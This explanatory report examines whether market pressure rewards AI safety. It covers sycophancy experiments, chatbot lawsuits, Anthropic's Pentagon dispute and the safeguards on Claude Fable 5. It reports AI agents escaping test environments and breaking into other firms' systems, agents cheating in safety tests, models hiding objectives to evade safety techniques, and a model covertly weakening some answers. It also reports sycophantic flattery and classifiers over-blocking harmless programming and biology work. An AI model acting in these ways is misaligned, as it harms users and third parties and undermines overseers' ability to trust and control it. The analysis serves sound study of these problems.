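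OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and newer models had adjustable warmth and a "Friendly" style. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly over the colder personality of GPT-4o's replacement. The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted to keep GPT-4o, because it was no longer the default and only paying customers could select it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that developers could still use the retired models through the API.

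### How much flattery do people want?

The people in OpenAI's A/B test may have liked the April model for its better memory or better answers about science rather than its flattery. Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the effects of these improvements.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in the United States. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that sided with either the writer or the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified. The final version in *Science* (2026) added a third experiment, in which 801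 people read answers that supposedly came from either a person or an AI.

Flattered participants rated themselves as more in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had not. Yet the flattered participants rated the model's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two original experiments, they also trusted the model 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

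The effect on behaviour is convincing, but the effect on demand is harder to interpret. The alternative to the flattering chatbot disapproved of the user, so people may simply have disliked being scolded. People who say they would use a model again also may not do so.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots and then choose one to continue with. One chatbot was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, presenting several perspectives without taking sides. Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

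Two other studies suggest that users' preference for flattery has a limit. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and tested how often it answered correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed back. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to flatter heavily. About 400 people then discussed policy or drafted emails with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions higher than the one with no special instructions.

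In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that extra flattery slightly reduced demand. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, some of them after chatting with an AI. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported what the participant was already inclined to do, compared with 77% for a more sycophantic version. Participants found the more sycophantic version a little less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The researchers also tested 102 other models and found that all of them were sycophantic, but saw no upward trend since 2024.

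Conlon and Schwardmann think people probably like a moderate amount of agreement and existing models already supply it, which would explain how these results fit together. A company annoys its customers if it goes far beyond that level, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and loses approval if it falls far below it. Competition should then keep flattery close to the level people enjoy rather than the level at which the model is most accurate.

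That level may do less damage than most researchers expect. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, apparently because it supplied useful information along with the agreement. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect either way. About 82% of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push such people further apart. Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that received no advice, so their experiments cannot show whether flattered users ended up worse off than if they had never consulted an AI.

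### Training for sales, votes and attention

A flattering model's answers go to the user who prefers it, but when a shop buys a model's services to write advertisements, any lies harm the shop's customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models learn from success in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

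The researchers used two open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, each with 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote two versions of every item. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, played twenty people with different life stories, who commented on the versions and each chose one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version that the majority preferred and to predict the audience's comments. A larger model checked the new texts for false claims against the original descriptions, biographies and articles.

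| Market | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

(A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.)

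False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also increased for both models.

El and Zou's summary overstates these results. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The "increase in sales" is a gain in win rate, and the 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The strongest result is on social media, where Qwen's false claims nearly tripled, but Llama's fell.

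When El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, the participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as the simulated audience had predicted. But the participants were not spending their own money, and real shoppers can also return a product and leave a bad review. Nobody ran the same check for elections or social media.

The harms varied more with the audience than the gains did. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, income and education. Training still raised win rates, and it still increased misleading sales pitches and populist language. But on average, false claims in campaign statements did not increase, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The simulations are therefore decent evidence that training on approval can produce deception, but poor evidence of how much it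 would produce in a real market.

When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, a company safeguard rejected the job because of its subject. They found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Approval now, harm later

OpenAI's users and El and Zou's simulated shoppers both judged answers when they read them. Someone who follows flattering advice and loses a friend over it will probably not return to the conversation to press thumbs-down. If a company keeps whichever version earns the most approval, it can make its model less safe without anyone there wanting to. Its competitors will be under pressure to do the same, since they would all call the result an improvement in quality. In terms of the earlier inequality, the benefit *b* of resisting sycophancy was negative in OpenAI's A/B test because the more sycophantic version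 brought people back more often.

Averages also hide harm that falls heavily on a few people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That would be about 560,000 people, but a small A/B test would include very few of them, and they might well be among its most enthusiastic participants. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT had followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (It did not establish that heavy use was the cause.)

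Defenders of the market can reply that a company wants to keep its customers for years and will lose them if its advice turns out badly. OpenAI said after the April episode that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again, so a company can make a model more popular without making it more flattering.

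The evidence that trust will correct the problem is weaker. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering model as objective or fair. Users who mistake flattery for honesty are unlikely to reject a model because of it. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom talked to an assigned chatbot every other day. Those with the sycophantic chatbot did not tire of it, and felt increasingly understood. By the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Three weeks may be too short for distrust to develop.

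None of these experiments tested business buyers, who ought to be more demanding because a firm that acts on bad advice loses money. The closest evidence is Naveed and Fain's email task, in which the finished emails did not differ significantly in quality between the accurate and flattering versions. An employer looking only at the emails would have had little reason to pay for the accurate version.

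Some business customers want their users to become more attached to chatbots. In 2020 one of OpenAI's customers was Replika, an app that lets people create chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with their chatbots, and Replika began charging for erotic messages. OpenAI's staff argued about whether this was manipulation or a free choice by adults. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. That voluntary rule lasted about four years, until Altman announced in October 2025 that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

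### Lawsuits and California's chatbot law

Legal complaints about chatbots began before the April update. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In March 2025 a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about OpenAI after her son had what *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* calls a "delusional breakdown".

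The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him practical instructions. His parents sued on 26 August. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, though it later denied in court that ChatGPT had caused his death. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, four over deaths and three over delusions and other psychological harm. By the end of that month, The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died.

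The dates suggest that OpenAI made its model less flattering before the lawsuits against it, and added protections for teenagers after them.

| Date | What OpenAI changed | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | Began withdrawing the flattering update | Public ridicule |
| 7 August 2025 | Made the less validating GPT-5 the default | Reports of delusions, and its own research |
| 29 September 2025 | Introduced parental controls | The Raine lawsuit |
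| October 2025 | Improved detection of distress, but also promised a friendlier ChatGPT | The lawsuit, and complaints that GPT-5 was cold |
| January 2026 | Had rolled out age prediction in most markets | More lawsuits, and a new Californian law |

The order of events does not prove what caused each change. Company lawyers could have foreseen a suit like the Raines' well before August, especially after the case against Character.AI.

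The Californian law, SB 243, had been before the legislature since January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", defined as systems that give humanlike answers, can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

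SB 243 does not require chatbots to disagree with users. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against reward techniques that encourage excessive use, which would have come closer to addressing the problem with GPT-4o. The law is more likely to preserve features such as break reminders, which OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions before Newsom signed it. Managers who later wanted to remove those reminders to meet a target for daily users could do so for adults, but they would risk lawsuits if they removed them for minors on any service the law covers.

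## Anthropic's business customers and its dispute with the Pentagon

Businesses ought to be more consistent in demanding safety than consumers, who pushed OpenAI both towards flattery and away from it. A firm that uses a model to prepare its accounts needs them to be right, and it may have lawyers and security staff who question a supplier before the firm signs a contract.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sells mainly to businesses and talks about safety more openly than its competitors. In 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models without restrictions, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Its sales therefore allow a rough comparison between the US government, which objected to its limits, and customers that did not.

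### Revenue and customers

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock-market listing, and it added third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that revenue from July to September was about twelve times that of a year earlier.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
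|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | – | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $0.6 billion |

(The first row is the total for the half-year minus the second quarter.)

Anthropic mainly blamed the third-quarter loss on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, neither of which shows how much the company spends on safety.

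More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them had each brought in more than $10 million. Net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier, was about 900%. In June, PitchBook (2026) had estimated it at 140% to 170%. PitchBook also estimated that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

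Judging by the retention figure, much of the growth seems to have come from existing customers who found more work for Claude. A reputation for safety might help win a first contract, but a company that spends nine times as much a year later probably does so because it finds the product useful.

Anthropic will need that growth to continue. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion due within a year. At last quarter's rate, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year. A company in this position would find it hard to keep a safety feature that drove away many of its customers.

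### Which models businesses pay for

The best independent evidence comes from Ramp, which supplies American companies with corporate cards and expense software and so can see what they buy. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* by Benaich (2026), an investor in AI companies. The index counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month, and 55.9% did so in September 2026. Payment records are better evidence than a manager's recollection, but Ramp's customers may not be typical of American business.

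The same data show how quickly the two leading sellers can change places. Anthropic had gained on OpenAI earlier in the year, but in August *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was recovering. In November, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian, who owns no shares in AI companies, found in *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026) that OpenAI's position in business spending was weakening again and Anthropic's was improving.

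OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter and said that more than half came from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. If businesses still supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue, as PitchBook had put it, they paid Anthropic between $13 billion and $14 billion that quarter. The comparison is rough because the two companies may count business revenue differently, but Anthropic seems to have been well ahead.

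### Why businesses choose a model

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead largely to its early decision to focus on business customers. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* named reliability, security and business value as the main obstacles to companies adopting AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) suggested that Anthropic could suffer if businesses rebelled against the cost, and quoted a finance chief who thought it impossible to make a three-year bet on any one supplier.

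Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, explained the slower third quarter differently. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he wrote that people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, that its Fable model had problems over data retention and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right, the quality of the models affected sales while Anthropic's reputation for safety stayed much the same.

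Surveys provide limited evidence about which AI models businesses choose and why. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Benaich points out that this measures reported use and cannot explain why a firm picked one model over another. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that publishes a yearly report on AI in large companies, has a stake in Anthropic, so its findings on which supplier businesses prefer need support from a source with no such stake.

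Even with a good survey, it would be hard to separate safety from the other things that businesses want. Suppose that a bank uses a model to read its email, and a criminal sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward account details. The bank will gladly pay for a model that ignores the instruction, but it will probably call this security rather than safety. Similarly, if a model doesn't invent figures, the bank will call it reliable. Both properties make harm less likely and protect the buyer. But the bank has no business reason to pay extra for a safeguard against biological weapons.

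Some recent accidents have blurred the distinction. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the incidents involved agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The victims were third parties, but also the kind of firm that buys AI.

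In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed these dangers on stage at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, where he was also helping to launch a product. He called for more investment in safety and for industry-wide standards. Anthropic evidently did not think that talking about danger would put off business customers, but this does not show that any of them bought more Claude because of it.

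### Cheating and market position

In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests on AI agents. Gray Swan's figures show the share of runs in which each model cheated across 25 scenarios. East Money also reported the figures that month.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
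| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This is only weak support for the view that safety helps sell AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both have low cheating rates and large business sales, but Anthropic sold more than OpenAI even though its model cheated about five times as often. Google's position depends on which of its models one picks.

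Four companies are too few to settle the question. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so even if safety and sales were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that the two rankings matched exactly. The companies also differ in coding ability, price, sales staff and money. A company with excellent engineers may make models that write better software and also cheat less, and a company with high revenue can afford more safety work. Either would produce a correlation between safety and sales even if no customer chose a model for its safety.

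Customers who bought a model in the third quarter also couldn't have consulted a tracker that appeared in December. An agent that cheats mostly harms its user, who pays for work the agent hasn't done, so a low rate of cheating is not evidence that the model protects anyone else.

A better test would be to offer businesses two versions of the same model that differed only in a single safeguard and in price. If that weren't possible, researchers could follow a supplier's existing customers after it changed only the safeguard.

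### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is useful evidence about a company's motives, because investors can sue if it leaves out important risks or makes misleading claims. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The same section of Meta's prospectus had 15,600 words.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes several warnings that are very unusual for a company selling shares. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company might become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Anthropic also depends on those models for a growing share of its code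 and safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to correct it.

Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. By Baker's calculation, a company loses the incentive for safety once the damage exceeds what it can pay, and insurance would not restore that incentive if insurers could not cover the damage either.

Critics disagreed about whether all this was candid. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about risks to everyone else. This is partly because a prospectus exists to inform investors. The emphasis still matters here, because harm to other people becomes a risk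 factor when it might lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales, and much of that harm leads to none of these.

On 12 September Amodei had published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's later prospectus as a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to take the other steps only if competitors did the same. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. These positions are consistent if Anthropic sincerely wants the industry to slow down but is unwilling to go first.

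### The uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. The government would not accept any restrictions.

These limits were conditions of use, which can exist without any safety feature in the model. But they are a good example of protection against third-party harm, because the people a government watches or attacks are not the customer. The customer here regarded the protection as a defect.

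In February 2026, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger the government's systems. Fortune (2026) noted that the government typically reserves this label for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic challenged the government in court and received conflicting rulings. In August a federal district court in California largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Because the California ruling concerned a parallel designation under a different law, Anthropic could win that case and still remain a designated risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court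 to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

The majority in Washington accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning could affect more than the two uses in dispute. A developer can update a safeguard, or cut off a customer who abuses the model, only because it keeps some control after the sale. Most business customers tolerate this control. An army has better reasons to object, since it may not want a private company to be able to change a system during a war. If other governments reason the same way, they will favour suppliers that give up control, or open-weight models that they can run themselves.

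### How customers reacted

Anthropic had said that the government's action could put billions of dollars in revenue at risk. In the prospectus, it warned that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Its total sales show no sign of such a loss. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation. At the start of June the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the quarter, and it took in $11.6 billion, even though a separate government order that month made it suspend its two newest models. Some customers may well have left or bought less, since growth this fast can hide many cancellations, and nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold without the dispute.

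The growth also does not prove that businesses admired the refusal. A retailer that uses Claude to write software has no use for autonomous weapons, so the restriction does not affect it. Its decision to stay shows only that it did not object to the policy or fear the government's label enough to leave.

People who use Claude at home may have felt more strongly about the dispute, but even a large effect on downloads and subscriptions would have changed Anthropic's revenue very little. PitchBook's estimate implies that consumers supply about a fifth of that revenue, so if they spent 25% more, the total would rise by only 5%.

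OpenAI was the rival best placed to gain, but its recovery among Ramp's customers came in the summer, several months after the designation and at about the time people were complaining about Anthropic's models. If businesses had been leaving Anthropic because of the Pentagon, they should have started sooner and kept leaving after the September ruling went against Anthropic. Instead, Ramp found Anthropic gaining again in November.

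The dispute did not deter investors either. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, while the case was still open, and its shares rose on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

In the earlier inequality, *F* is the penalty for removing a protection. In this dispute, the state penalised Anthropic for keeping one, so the lost government business belongs with the costs *c*. Anthropic could bear that loss partly because it had so many other customers. Losing billions would have been alarming in the first quarter, when its entire revenue was $4.7 billion, but much less so by the third. A developer that depended on military contracts would probably have given in.

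### Marketing, conviction and commercial advantage

Cynics regard Anthropic's warnings as advertising, since calling a model dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has some sympathy with them in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026). He noted that Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model as too dangerous for public release, then two months later released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. He asked why a company so worried would release the model at all, and why it would then resist a government that restricted the model.

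He begins by noting that the leading developers have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that cheaper open-weight competitors soon imitate. If customers come to see models as interchangeable, most of the profit will go to other companies, such as those that make the chips or control access to users. Anthropic therefore has ordinary commercial reasons to release its best models quickly and keep its customers.

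Thompson thinks Anthropic stands out because it sincerely believes its own justifications. White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes him arguing that the company thinks it alone takes superintelligence seriously enough to worry about it properly. On that view, almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead can count as a contribution to safety, including hard bargaining and a fight with the government. Thompson contrasted this with OpenAI, which he thought had lost its lead partly because of internal conflict over what kind of company it should be.

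Thompson's argument explains why Anthropic refused the Pentagon, which the cynics' version does not. The refusal put billions of dollars at risk when Anthropic was much smaller, and it would have been a reckless way to seek publicity. But his theory is hard to refute, because a sincere company and a calculating one would both have released Fable. One way to look for a difference is to examine which limits the company keeps. If conviction works as Thompson describes, Anthropic should keep limits that leave its lead intact and give up those that would let a rival overtake it.

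The record so far fits that pattern. Anthropic refused to yield on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which few of its other customers wanted. In the same period it weakened its safety pledge, as *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) noted, and it made most of its plans for slowing down depend on its competitors. But two or three decisions by one company are weak evidence, and Anthropic could reply that losing the lead to a less careful developer would make the world more dangerous.

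A limit that many paying customers disliked would be a harder case. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would reconsider some of their models' refusals as they faced more competition from Chinese open-weight models that are likely to answer anything.

Anthropic's directors can turn down a profitable deal that conflicts with the company's public purpose, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to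 measure that benefit, so the duty permits a costly safety policy without clearly requiring one.

The decision will mostly rest with a few people. A company controlled by Anthropic's seven founders holds a share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the trust to run the company once enough of the founders have left, and he describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If the founders' convictions kept the limits on military use in place, those limits may not last long after the founders leave.

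## Claude Fable 5: safeguards that users disliked and a government suspension

Anthropic's limits on military use do not inconvenience most of its customers. The safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 protect third parties from cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they also blocked harmless work by programmers and biologists, and many users complained. Three days after Anthropic released the model in June 2026, the US government intervened because someone had reported a way around the safeguards.

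### What the safeguards covered

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because criminals could have used its ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 9 June the company released a successor in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards, and anybody could buy it. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable then because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

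The most important safeguards were classifiers that Anthropic built to catch risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at *distillation* (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier triggered, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user saw a notice. The user still got an answer, which made this gentler than the refusals that voters on Chatbot Arena had strongly disliked.

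In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts every session in which a request went to Opus, so it does not show how many of those requests were harmless. The rate also varied widely between customers. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist could barely use it for work.

Anthropic expected many of these mistakes. A classifier often can't tell whether a person looking for a software flaw wants to repair it or exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that it made much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Such a margin can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are rare. For example, if one request in 100,000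 is dangerous, a classifier that catches every dangerous request but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones will block about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

Anthropic also began storing all business customers' traffic with the model for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. The company soon admitted that this had "real costs" with customers.

### A hidden restriction

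Users objected most loudly to a restriction they could not see. Fable's system card, a 319-page document about its safety, disclosed that the model would, without telling the user, give deliberately weakened answers to some requests for help developing advanced AI. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

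Goldman (2026) described the reaction in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies talk about safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use the model for its own AI research. Within about a day of the launch, the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

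Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Very few customers would have triggered it, but every customer had reason to dislike the secrecy. While it was hidden, a programmer who got a poor answer could not rule out the restriction as the cause.

The visible safeguards drew complaints too. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called these safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

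### The suspension

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

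The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service, had reported such a method. Anthropic replied that other public models could produce the same results, and that many users had found the safeguards too broad.

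On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic made three promises in exchange. It would search for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about any malicious use it found, and contribute to standards for later models.

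Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. Poireault (2026) also drew attention to these mistaken flags in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Users soon noticed the safeguards. *False Positives*, a July article, described developers' reports that Fable would not look for unused code without first switching to Opus. Programmers using C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble. Words in a file such as "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in Rust, could be enough to trigger a block. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, users also complained about blocks on basic biology questions, though the biology classifier had been very broad from the start.

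### What customers and Anthropic lost

Customers simultaneously lost the model on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and in the programming tool GitHub Copilot. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that running sessions began to fail. But Forrester's *Total Recall* noted that most large companies had not yet built Fable into their systems, because it had been on sale for only three days. A shutdown a year later would probably have done them much more damage.

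The order left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the best model that customers could use, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*, so OpenAI might have been expected to gain. Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, but then recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. In July, 43.5% of the American businesses in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* paid Anthropic, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. The August figure was 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

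These figures make a mass departure unlikely, but they would not show whether a company had moved its hardest work to OpenAI and kept a smaller Claude subscription. OpenAI's revenue grew quickly that summer, though the suspension is probably not the main reason. The growth followed the launch of GPT-5.6, which was much cheaper than Fable and became widely available only after Fable had returned.

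Fable sold poorly. In Willison's summary of Ramp's July data, it ranked behind Opus 4.8, which took 28.0% of business spending on Anthropic's models, and Sonnet 4.6, which took 8.3%. Opus 5, a cheaper model released on 24 July, soon overtook it too. Strict safeguards, the 30-day data rule and fear of another shutdown may have contributed. But Ramp's figures and Willison's reading of them both fit the simpler explanation that Fable was expensive. It cost $10 per million tokens (pieces of text) that a customer sent and $50 per million that it wrote. Anthropic has since cut those prices to $8 and $40 for the current version, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

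### Which safeguards Anthropic relaxed

Once Fable was back on sale, Anthropic changed most of the safeguards that customers had complained about.

| Safeguard | At launch | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Broader than on any earlier Claude model | Broader still from 1 July, then about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 |
| Biology classifiers | Blocked almost all biology questions | About 85% fewer switches to Opus from 7 August |
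| Limits on help with developing AI | Hidden | Visible |
| 30-day data retention | Required for all traffic | Waived for eligible business customers with Fable 5.1 |
| Measures against distillation | Sent suspicious requests to Opus | Stricter with Fable 5.1 |

(The 60% figure is an average for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.)

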